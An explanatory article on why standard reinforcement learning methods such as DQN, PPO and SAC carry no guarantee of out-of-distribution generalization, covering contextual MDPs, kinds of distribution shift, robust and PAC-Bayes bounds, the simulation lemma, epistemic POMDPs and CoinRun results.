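# Out-of-distribution generalization in reinforcement learning and why standard methods do not guarantee it

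## What generalization means in reinforcement learning and what a guarantee would say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Developers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. An agent trains in a particular set of environments, such as the levels of one game or the rooms of one simulator. Generalization is its ability to do well in environments outside that set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the harder case, in which the new environments differ systematically from the training ones, as when a drone that learned to fly in still air has to fly in wind. Agents often fail in such environments, and the usual training methods come with no proof of how well an agent will do there.

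### A small navigation task

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which an agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid containing ten obstacles and a target. At each step, the agent's action is to move one cell up, down, left or right, or to stay. If it tries to move into an obstacle or off the edge, it remains where it was. The state is the whole arrangement of agent, obstacles and target, but the agent receives only an observation, a small window of the grid centred on its cell. The reward is −0.0001 for each move, −10 for hitting an obstacle and +10 for reaching the target. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

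The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. An agent that reaches the target on its fortieth move without a collision has a return of about 9.996. Theorists usually multiply the reward at step *t* by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the forty-move route has a discounted return of about 6.75 and a sixty-move route about 5.52, so discounting favors shorter routes.

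The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities *P*, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to fix those chances. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the expected discounted return of a policy π as

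$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Training is a search for a policy π with a high expected return. The expected return also depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so the same policy can have a different expected return when they change.

Three training algorithms recur in the literature on generalization, and none of their objectives has a term that refers to environments the agent has not trained in. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network on stored experience to predict the return that will follow each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward while removing the incentive to change an action's probability by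 more than a small factor in one update. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed SAC, which maximizes both reward and the randomness of the agent's actions, so that the agent tries a wider range of actions during training.

### From one environment to many

Describing generalization to new environments requires a model that includes more than one environment. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced such a model, motivated by websites whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. These background facts are called the context. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs, one for each context, that share the same states and actions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to benchmarks, where the context is the random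 seed, level number or list of parameters that specifies an environment. The context changes only between episodes, and the agent may or may not observe it. For example, a delivery robot is given its destination but usually has no measurement of the floor's friction.

Write $M_c$ for the MDP that belongs to context *c*, and $R(\pi,M_c)$ for the policy's expected return in it. Training and test performance are then two averages of the same quantity, over two distributions of contexts:

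$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{train}}}\,R(\pi,M_c),\qquad J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\,R(\pi,M_c).$$

Researchers often report the generalization gap, $J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{test}}$, but it can mislead. A policy that acts at random typically has a gap near zero because it is equally bad everywhere, and an easy test set shrinks the gap of any policy. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using test return as the main measure and reporting the gap alongside it. They also restrict the problem to the zero-shot case, in which the agent gets no further training in the test environments.

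Three settings differ in how the training and test distributions are related. In the oldest, training and testing use the same single context, so the gap is zero by construction. Most work on Atari games and the MuJoCo physics simulator was of this kind. In-distribution generalization means that training uses a finite sample of contexts and testing uses new ones from the same source. In the grid task, a random generator might produce 200 obstacle layouts for training and new layouts for the test. OOD generalization means that the source itself changes, for example from a generator that places ten obstacles to one that places forty. A rare layout is not necessarily OOD, because the term describes a change in the distribution. A uniform generator will very rarely crowd all ten obstacles into one corner, but such a grid is still in-distribution.

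Researchers use the term OOD more loosely than this. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, found no consensus on what it means in reinforcement learning and proposed two cases: the agent reaches a state it met too seldom in training, or the environment responds to its actions with different probabilities than in training. The first case can occur even in an unchanged environment, because the states an agent sees depend on its own behaviour. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, count a new distribution as OOD only if the policy performs worse on it. By their definition, new wall colours are not OOD for a drone that ignores colour. Comparing context distributions has the advantage of separating whether the environment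 changed from whether the change did any harm.

### Five things that can change

"The environment changed" still leaves open what changed. Wibowo and colleagues break a single step of interaction into the parts that generate it. With *s* for the state, *o* for the observation, *a* for the action, *s′* for the next state and *r* for the reward, the joint probability of one step is

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

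Each factor has its own mechanism behind it, and a shift is a change in at least one of them. The factor $p(s)$ counts as a mechanism of its own only at the start of an episode, since every later state follows from the transitions. In their grid experiments Wibowo and colleagues altered one mechanism at a time:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the bottom side | It starts on the right side |
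| Observation | The window shows the cells around the agent | The window's contents slide by one cell along both axes |
| Execution of the policy | The agent acts on the network's exact outputs | It acts on outputs rounded to a fixed step size |
| Transitions | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 per collision, +10 at the target | −0.1 per move, −1 per collision, +1 at the target |

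They made these changes partway through training and let the agent go on learning, which they call a non-stationary regime. The same five changes would be OOD shifts if made between training and test. Four of them fit inside the contextual MDP, where the context may set the starting states, observations, transitions and rewards. The fifth, rounding the network's outputs, changes the agent instead of the environment. A developer can cause such a shift by shrinking a network to fit a cheaper chip.

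The gap can be meaningless when the rewards change, as in the reward row. The agent that took forty moves to reach the target earns 9.996 under the old rewards and about −2.9 under the new ones for exactly the same behaviour, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure its skill.

Moving obstacles create a shift only if the rule governing their movement changes. If that rule stays fixed throughout training and testing, the agent sees something different at every step, but the mechanism stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues also show that a shift can be undetectable from the agent's first observations. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and someone has mirrored the camera. It initially observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so the first images don't reveal that both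 the distribution of starting states and how the camera shows the agent's position have changed. The change becomes detectable only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

### Three forms of guarantee

A guarantee is a proved bound on performance, together with the assumptions under which it holds. The contextual MDP alone is too general to support such a bound. Kirk and colleagues do not prove this, but they point out that it is easy to construct families of environments in which the training contexts do not help with the test contexts. Every guarantee therefore adds an assumption about how the new environments relate to the old ones, and the three common forms of guarantee add different assumptions.

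**An average that holds with high probability.** Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, measure performance by a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe flight. Their method produces a probability distribution *Q* over policies, from which the robot draws the one it uses. Let $C_S(Q)$ be the average cost on *N* training environments and $C_D(Q)$ the expected cost over the whole distribution *D* that these came from. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

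$$C_D(Q)\;\le\; C_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Unless the training sample was highly unrepresentative, the average cost in new environments from the same source exceeds the training cost by at most the square-root term. $Q_0$ is a distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing any training environment, and KL measures how far training has moved *Q* away from it. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is about 0.07 if *Q* has not moved and 0.12 at a KL of 20. At a KL of 2,000 the term exceeds 1, and the bound is still true but vacuous, because the cost was already known not to exceed 1.

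The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of training environments, and is not the chance of success in the next environment. The bound also covers only the average, so a policy with an expected failure rate of 5% may fail every time in one rare kind of room. The theorem requires the training environments to be independent draws from *D* and the new ones to come from *D* as well, so it guarantees only in-distribution generalization. Majumdar and colleagues extend it to a different test distribution by assuming a limit on how far that distribution lies from *D*.

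**A worst case over an uncertainty set.** Here the designer lists the changes to protect against, as a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities. One such set contains every table of transition probabilities whose entries all lie within some ε of the estimated ones. The policy's guaranteed return is the lowest it can have anywhere in the set, and the robust MDP problem is to make that lowest value as high as possible:

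$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

Whichever of the listed environments is the real one, the expected return will be at least this much. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions. One leads to a good state worth a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state worth nothing, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains two environments, which differ only in which action is the good one. A policy without memory can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability each time, and with γ = 0.9 its guaranteed return is 2.37. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe which state follows, and choose correctly from then on, for a guaranteed return of 4.29 out of a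 possible 4.74. This kind of guarantee is attractive for OOD problems because it requires no probabilities over environments. However, it covers only the environments in 𝒫, and a set of transition probabilities does not account for a miscalibrated camera unless the designer includes the camera in the model.

**A bound on the errors of an alarm.** The alarm leaves the policy as it is and tries to detect when conditions have become unfamiliar, so that the system can stop or hand over control. Farid and colleagues compare the expected cost $C_{D'}(\pi)$ in the new environments with the expected cost $C_D(\pi)$ on the training distribution. Their detector gives one of three answers, "worse", "not worse" or "unknown", and satisfies

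$$\Pr(\text{“worse”})\le\alpha\ \text{ if }\ C_{D'}(\pi)\le C_D(\pi),\qquad \Pr(\text{“not worse”})\le\beta\ \text{ if }\ C_{D'}(\pi)>C_D(\pi).$$

False alarms occur with probability at most α and false all-clears with probability at most β, and the user chooses both limits in advance. The method starts from an average guarantee of the kind above and checks for costs too high to be consistent with it. Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs, with a proved failure rate of at most 10%, and then gave it bowls. With α at 5%, the alarm went off after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. Because the method uses the costs of finished attempts, the robot has to fail a few times before the alarm goes off, which does little harm with bowls but could do a lot with aircraft. A detector that always answered "unknown" would also satisfy both bounds, so they mean little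 without a record of how often the detector gives a definite answer.

Many alarms have a guaranteed bound on only one of the two errors, false alarms and missed shifts. Conformal prediction, a popular way to set an alarm's threshold, calibrates the threshold on data from familiar conditions. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), this gives a false-alarm probability of at most δ on a successful run, provided that the calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also states that its guarantee applies only to in-distribution data. Prashant and colleagues calibrate their conformal detector on transitions from the training environment. With such data, the standard conformal argument limits false alarms, although they present the detector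 as guaranteeing a rate of true detections. How many real shifts it catches has to be measured experimentally. Even bounds on both errors would not guarantee the return after an alarm, which depends on whether there is a safe fallback.

### Why a benchmark score is none of these

A benchmark score is the average return, or success rate, that a policy achieved on the tested contexts. It can also give a guarantee about average performance if those contexts are independent draws from the distribution of interest and nobody used them to choose or tune the policy. For example, if a policy succeeds on 90 of 100 held-out levels that meet these conditions, Hoeffding's inequality, which Farid and colleagues also use in their alarm, gives a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. Published scores seldom come with that calculation, and the tuning condition is hard to meet once a benchmark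 is public and a whole field uses it to choose methods. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that later detectors can overfit the public collection of anomalies, and says the best defence is to test on families of anomalies that the developers have not seen.

This step is usually not available for OOD tests. A researcher chooses a handful of test conditions (double the friction, a new background, a tilted camera) rather than drawing them at random from the changes that deployment will bring, so the average score does not estimate an average over any distribution of changes. The lowest score does not establish a worst case either. If a policy's true return is 40 in the worst of six tested conditions, then its worst case over any larger set containing those six is 40 or less. A guarantee needs a lower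 bound on the worst-case return, but the benchmark gives only an upper bound. Wibowo and colleagues ask researchers who claim robustness to name the components and changes that their test covered, since good performance under one kind of shift does not establish good performance under another.

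## Why training scores alone cannot bound performance in a changed environment

Several reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to work, but the proofs cover only the environment in which the agent trains. An agent can score perfectly there and still fail completely after the environment changes.

### What the standard algorithms guarantee

In the tabular form of Q-learning, the method from which DQN descends, the agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every state and action. The number estimates the discounted return from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step the agent updates one entry, moving it a fraction η (the learning rate) towards the reward it just received plus the best value available from the next state:

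$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard theorem. Suppose the MDP is finite, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose also that the learning rates for each entry shrink at the right speed: their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite. Then the table converges, with probability one, to the table $Q^*$ of true optimal values, which solves

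$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big).$$

In this equation, *P* is the training environment's transition probabilities. Changing them generally changes $Q^*$, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the learned table to be near the new one. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) makes this dependence explicit by writing the limit as $q^*_M$, where *M* is the MDP. The requirement to visit every state is just as restrictive. If the level number is part of the state, the agent never visits the states of an unseen level, so their table entries keep their initial values. DQN's neural network does produce values for unseen states, but this theorem applies only to tables.

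A second kind of proof concerns improvement from one policy to the next. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much the expected return rises if the agent takes action *a* once in state *s* and otherwise follows its old policy. Adding up the advantages of the new policy's actions, over the states that the *old* policy visits, gives a prediction $L_P(\pi_{\text{new}})$ of the new policy's return. The prediction is slightly off because the new policy will visit different states. Schulman and colleagues bound the error:

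$$R(\pi_{\text{new}},P)\;\ge\;L_P(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2.$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage. *D* is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the old and new action probabilities. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.) If the policy does not change, the right-hand side equals the old return, so an algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every update never lowers the return, provided that it uses exact advantages.

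This bound also has the same *P* on both sides, so it compares two policies in one environment and does not limit how much a policy's performance can change between environments, as generalization requires. Even in the training environment, it guarantees improvement only for very small policy changes. The possible gain in $L_P$ grows in proportion to *D* and the penalty in proportion to $D^2$, and with γ = 0.99 the bound can guarantee an improvement only if *D* is below about 0.005. Schulman and colleagues found such steps too small to be practical. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average change in the policy over the visited states and estimates everything from samples, which gives up the strict guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes steps of this kind as "usually" improving the policy, and adds a bound on how much a single update can worsen it.

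These results are old, but the theory still relies on them. Two 2026 papers on training language models, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, present the 2015 bound as the reason limited policy updates raise the return.

### Two doors

A small example shows that a training score, however high, cannot by itself bound the score in a different environment.

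An agent stands before a red door and a blue door and may open one of them. The exit is behind one door and is worth a return of 1, and the other door is worth 0. In every training episode the red door is on the left and the exit is behind it. The rules "go left" and "go to the red door" both score 1, and they produce identical actions, observations and rewards throughout training. Then someone swaps the doors, so that blue is on the left and red is on the right. There are two possible tests:

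| | Exit | Score of "go left" | Score of "go to red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Left, behind red | 1 | 1 |
| Test A | Right, behind red | 0 | 1 |
| Test B | Left, behind blue | 1 | 0 |

The agent sees the same picture in both tests, so let *q* be the probability that it goes left in either one. Its expected score is 1 − *q* in test A and *q* in test B, so the lower of the two is at most 1/2. Choosing by coin toss achieves exactly 1/2 in both. The training data are the same whichever test follows, so no training algorithm can choose one *q* for test A and another for test B. More training episodes would not help, because each would repeat the first, and neither would a larger network, because it would receive the same data. With ten doors and ten possible tests, each with the exit behind a different door, the lowest expected score is at most 1/10.

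Results of this type are known as no-free-lunch arguments. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves the counterpart for supervised learning, where a program learns to label inputs from labelled examples. Suppose some inputs occur in the test but never in training. Two labelling rules can agree on all other inputs but give these inputs opposite labels. The training data fit both rules equally well, so whatever label the program learns to give a new input is wrong under at least one of them. If new inputs make up 20% of a test with two possible labels, the program's error is at least 10% under at least one of the rules.

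This is a worst case, since nobody picks test environments to defeat the agent, and real networks learn some rules more readily than others. A network that learns to use colour more readily than position will pass test A, and this kind of tendency probably explains much of the generalization that researchers observe. But the tendency comes from the network and the training algorithm, and it cannot be inferred from the training score of 1. Anyone who relies on it has to know that the coming test resembles A rather than B.

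A training episode with the doors swapped would separate colour from position, but it would not separate any other pair of cues that always appeared together in training, such as door colour and handle shape.

### When the change is small

Opening a given door has completely different results in the two tests. If the size of the change is limited, performance can be bounded again using the simulation lemma. The lemma comes from research on exploration, where it bounds the error in a policy's predicted value when the agent's model of the environment is slightly wrong. The same mathematics applies if we treat the training environment as the model and the deployment environment as the real one.

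Suppose that an episode lasts *H* steps, that every return lies between 0 and 1, and that the rewards are the same in both environments. For every state and action, let the total variation distance between the two distributions over next states be at most ξ. Now run the same policy in both environments from the same starting state, using the same random numbers to choose actions. While the two copies are in the same state they take the same action. A total variation distance of at most ξ means that one can draw the two next states together in such a way that they coincide with probability at least 1 − ξ. The copies therefore remain together for the whole episode with probability at least $(1-\xi)^H$. If they do, their returns are equal, and if they part, their returns differ by at most 1. Hence

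$$|R(\pi,P)-R(\pi,P')|\;\le\;1-(1-\xi)^H\;\le\;H\xi.$$

The last expression is the usual form of the lemma, in which the loss is at most the horizon times the change per step. If the rewards may also differ by up to $\xi_r$ per step, the bound becomes $H\xi+H\xi_r$ (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021, *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*).

Consider a walking robot that earns a return of 1 for completing 100 steps and 0 if it falls. It never falls in training. In the new environment each step carries some chance of a fatal slip:

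| Chance of a slip per step | Usual bound on the loss, *H*ξ | Actual loss, 1 − (1 − ξ)^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.99 |

At a 1% chance of slipping, the bound is 1, which is vacuous, while the actual loss is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the gap to double counting. The usual proof counts the full change ξ at every step, even for episodes that have already diverged. They track only the share of episodes in which the two environments still agree, and each step removes at most a fraction ξ of that share. For discounted returns with γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. With ξ = 0.01, the usual bound on the loss is 99, and theirs is about 50. They also prove that their bound is the best possible,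 using a pair of two-state environments much like the robot example. The agent stays in the rewarding state forever in one environment and occasionally drops into a state with no reward in the other. So even a better proof could not rule out the loss of 0.63 if all we know is that each transition changed by at most 1%.

These bounds limit how much one policy's return can differ between two environments. A developer may also care about regret, which is the best achievable return in the new environment minus the return the agent gets there. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that was optimal in the training environment has regret of at most twice the bound.

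The lemma guarantees performance under change only if the limit ξ holds for every state and action, including those the agent never tried. Training data cannot establish this limit because ξ depends on the new environment. Many ordinary changes also raise ξ to its maximum of 1. If a move that used to lead to an open cell now always hits a wall, the total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions is 1, even if nothing else in the maze is different. The bound is then vacuous for any horizon. Harmless changes, such as new wall colours, can also raise ξ to 1 when colour is part of the state.

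### Similar environments that are still expensive to learn

Perhaps size is the wrong measure of similarity. Malik and colleagues ask what environments would have to share for an agent to learn a policy that works across all of them using a reasonable number of queries. In each query, the agent picks any state and action in a simulator and receives the reward and a next state. Drawing new environments from the distribution 𝒟 does not count as a query. The training and test environments both come from 𝒟, so the problem is in-distribution generalization.

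Weak proximity requires that all the environments have the same states and actions, that their rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and their transitions by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation, and that a single policy comes within α of the best possible return in every environment *from the starting state*. Strong proximity also requires this policy to be within α of the best possible return *from every state*.

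Weak proximity sounds generous, since it ensures that a single good policy exists for all the environments. Malik and colleagues prove that finding it can nevertheless be hopeless. For every *k* ≥ 3 there is a distribution 𝒟 over deterministic MDPs that satisfies weak proximity with $\xi_r=\Theta(1/H)$, $\xi_{tr}=0$ and α = 0, and in which a known algorithm solves any single environment optimally, from any state, with $O(|\mathcal{A}|H^k)$ queries. Yet any algorithm, randomized or not, needs

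$$\Omega\big(\min\{|\mathcal{A}|^H,\,2^d\}\big)$$

queries to find, with probability at least 1/2, a policy whose average return over 𝒟 is within 1/4 of that of the best linear policy. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and *d* is the number of features that describe a state and action. A linear policy ranks actions by a weighted sum of those features. The symbols Θ, *O* and Ω mean "in proportion to", "at most in proportion to" and "at least in proportion to". Each single environment thus takes a number of queries that is polynomial in *H*, while the shared policy takes exponentially many.

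In the proof, every environment is the same binary tree of depth *H*, and the agent goes left or right at each step. Halfway down, the tree has split into roughly $2^{H/2}$ subtrees. In one of these subtrees, the path to a particular leaf earns a total reward of 1 in every environment. Each of the other subtrees also contains one path worth 1, but its position varies between environments. All other paths earn less than 1. The reward is spread along the lower half of the path in amounts of order 1/*H*, which is why the environments count as similar.

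Solving any one environment is easy. The agent enters an arbitrary subtree, searches a modest number of places for the first instalment of reward, and follows the rewards down. The path it finds is almost certainly an ordinary one, which earns 1 in this environment but at most 2/*H* averaged over all the environments. Only the special path averages 1, and the agent cannot recognize the subtree containing that path without looking inside. In this tree, it could check the subtrees one at a time, which takes on the order of $2^{H/2}$ queries. The construction therefore seems to support a smaller exponent than the theorem states, but the number of queries is still exponential in *H*. For *H* = 100, there are more than 10^14 subtrees.

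The same obstacle appears if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by an amount of order 1/*H*. It also affects meta-learning, in which the agent uses its training to adapt quickly to each new environment. Malik and colleagues prove that a real speed-up at test time can require an exponential number of training queries. By the simulation lemma, a good policy for one environment is good for all of them if the differences per step are far smaller than 1/*H*. The difficulty rises abruptly once the differences are of order 1/*H*, when finding a good shared policy can take exponentially long.

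Their positive result uses strong proximity. It applies when the environments share the same deterministic transitions and the agent has an estimate, accurate to within β, of the best return still available from any state it reaches. The algorithm builds its policy one step at a time. At each step it draws *n* environments, averages the estimated value of each action over them, and fixes the action with the highest average. With

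$$n=\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

environments per step, its average return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within $\epsilon+3\alpha H+3\beta H$ of the best possible.

In the hidden-path tree this averaging would fail, because every subtree contains a path worth 1 in every environment, so all subtrees look equally good from the nodes above them. Strong proximity excludes such trees because it requires one policy to remain good from whatever state the agent has reached. The rewards may then differ by any amount. The number of environments required is polynomial but still large. With 100 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 10.6 million environments per step. If α and β are each 0.001, they add 0.6 to the permitted loss, out of a maximum return of 1. Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one, several steps away from practice.

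### An agent that does not know which environment it is in

The lower bound concerns how hard it is to find a good policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that maximizing the training return may itself be the wrong objective, even when the training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

In one thought experiment, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map reading scores 100% and standard training selects it. In new zoos, the robot will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would have worked better, even though it was the worse strategy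 in every training zoo.

Nothing is hidden in this task in the ordinary sense, because the map contains the answer. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues model this lack as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent does not see the full state. The designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments that might exist. The training data 𝒟 (here a set of observations, not a distribution) rule some of these out and make others more likely, which gives a posterior distribution. Each episode of the "epistemic POMDP" begins by drawing one environment *M* from the posterior. The agent then acts in it, observing its states as usual but not which environment it is. If the true environment really is a draw from the prior, then the expected test return of a policy π is exactly its return in this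 POMDP:

$$J_{\text{POMDP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[R(\pi,M)\big].$$

The best policy for this objective is often quite different from the best policy for the training environments. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right or has taken 20 steps. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures, and it learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is optimal if that answer is always right. When the agent misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended.

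Two variants had the same training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other crossed off each wrong category and tried the next most likely one. If the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, repeating a wrong guess loses 20 points on each of the remaining 10%, for an average return of −2. Crossing off categories loses at most 9 points on each of those pictures, for an average of at least −0.9. An agent without memory cannot cross off categories, so its best policy is to choose each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. For two categories with likelihoods of 80% and 20%, it would guess them in a ratio of two to one.

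A policy that is optimal in most of the environments that fit the data can still do worse on average than choosing actions at random. Suppose one action earns 1 per step in 99% of these environments and −199 in the other 1%, while a second action always earns 0. Always taking the first action is optimal in 99% of the environments, but its expected reward is −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random has an expected reward of −0.5 per step.

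Adding randomness everywhere, as SAC does, does not solve the problem in general, because the agent needs randomness only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a tree whose goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost leaf, with equal probability. The best memoryless policy chooses at random once, at the top, and then goes straight down one side, reaching the goal on half of its attempts. If the tree has 20 levels and the agent also takes a wrong turn 5% of the time at each lower level, its success rate falls to about 19%.

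Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for any realistic game, so LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), a method introduced in 2021, uses an approximation. It trains four policies with PPO, each on a separate random resample of the training levels, and penalizes each policy for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An action therefore keeps a substantial probability even if only one of the policies favours it.

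"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult: Epistemic POMDPs and Implicit Partial Observability" compares ordinary PPO with LEEP, which trains an ensemble of four networks with a penalty for disagreement. The comparison used four games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, with 200 training levels per game and five runs. LEEP had a clearly higher test return in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP's did not decline. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the gain did not come just from training four networks.

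The experiment supports the diagnosis, but four policies trained on resampled levels only roughly approximate a posterior, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Resampling the training levels also cannot produce a kind of environment that none of them contains. Even the exact equation above holds only if the prior is right, which for an OOD test requires the designer to have given the new kind of environment some probability in advance.

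### What has to be assumed

Supervised learning has a bound that separates what a training score provides from what someone must add. Zhao presents it in the form due to Ben-David and collaborators. For a classifier *h* chosen from a class of candidates,

$$\text{test error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda^*.$$

Both errors are averages over whole distributions. Any two candidates disagree on some fraction of inputs, and the discrepancy *d* is twice the largest change in that fraction between the training and test inputs, taken over all pairs of candidates. Estimating *d* requires test inputs but not their correct labels. The term λ* is the smallest sum of training and test error that any one candidate achieves. Determining its size requires either labels from the test environment or an assumption.

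The bound applies to the two-door example if we treat the agent's choice as a label for the picture it sees. The candidates, "go left" and "go to red", both have a training error of 0. They agree on every training picture and disagree on every test picture, so *d* is 2 and the bound allows a test error of 1. The bound has to be vacuous here, because a candidate with no training error can be wrong on every test picture.

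Suppose the designer assumes that the exit stays behind the red door and removes "go left" from the candidates. With only one candidate left, there is no disagreement and *d* falls to 0. The term λ* is 0 in test A and 1 in test B, so the assumption gives a perfect guarantee for test A and none for test B. An assumption like this, that some relation survives the change, is called an invariance assumption.

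Other assumptions lead to other numbers, even though the training score is 1 in every case. A designer who puts both tests into an uncertainty set can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin. A designer who considers test A 90% likely can expect an average of 0.9 from "go to red", but only if the 90% is right.

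## CoinRun and Procgen: new levels from the same generator

Researchers used to train and test most game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score as well by memorizing the levels as by learning the game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to distinguish the two. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, as does running out of time after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward, so the average return shows what share of the levels the agent solves.

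A program called the generator builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2^32 seeds, or about 4.3 billion. In the contextual MDP, the seed is the context.

### How many levels an agent needs

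Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. They then scored each agent over 10,000 episodes on new levels, and repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets. With a deep network called IMPALA, the agents solved these percentages of levels:

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved among new levels | Gap |
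|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

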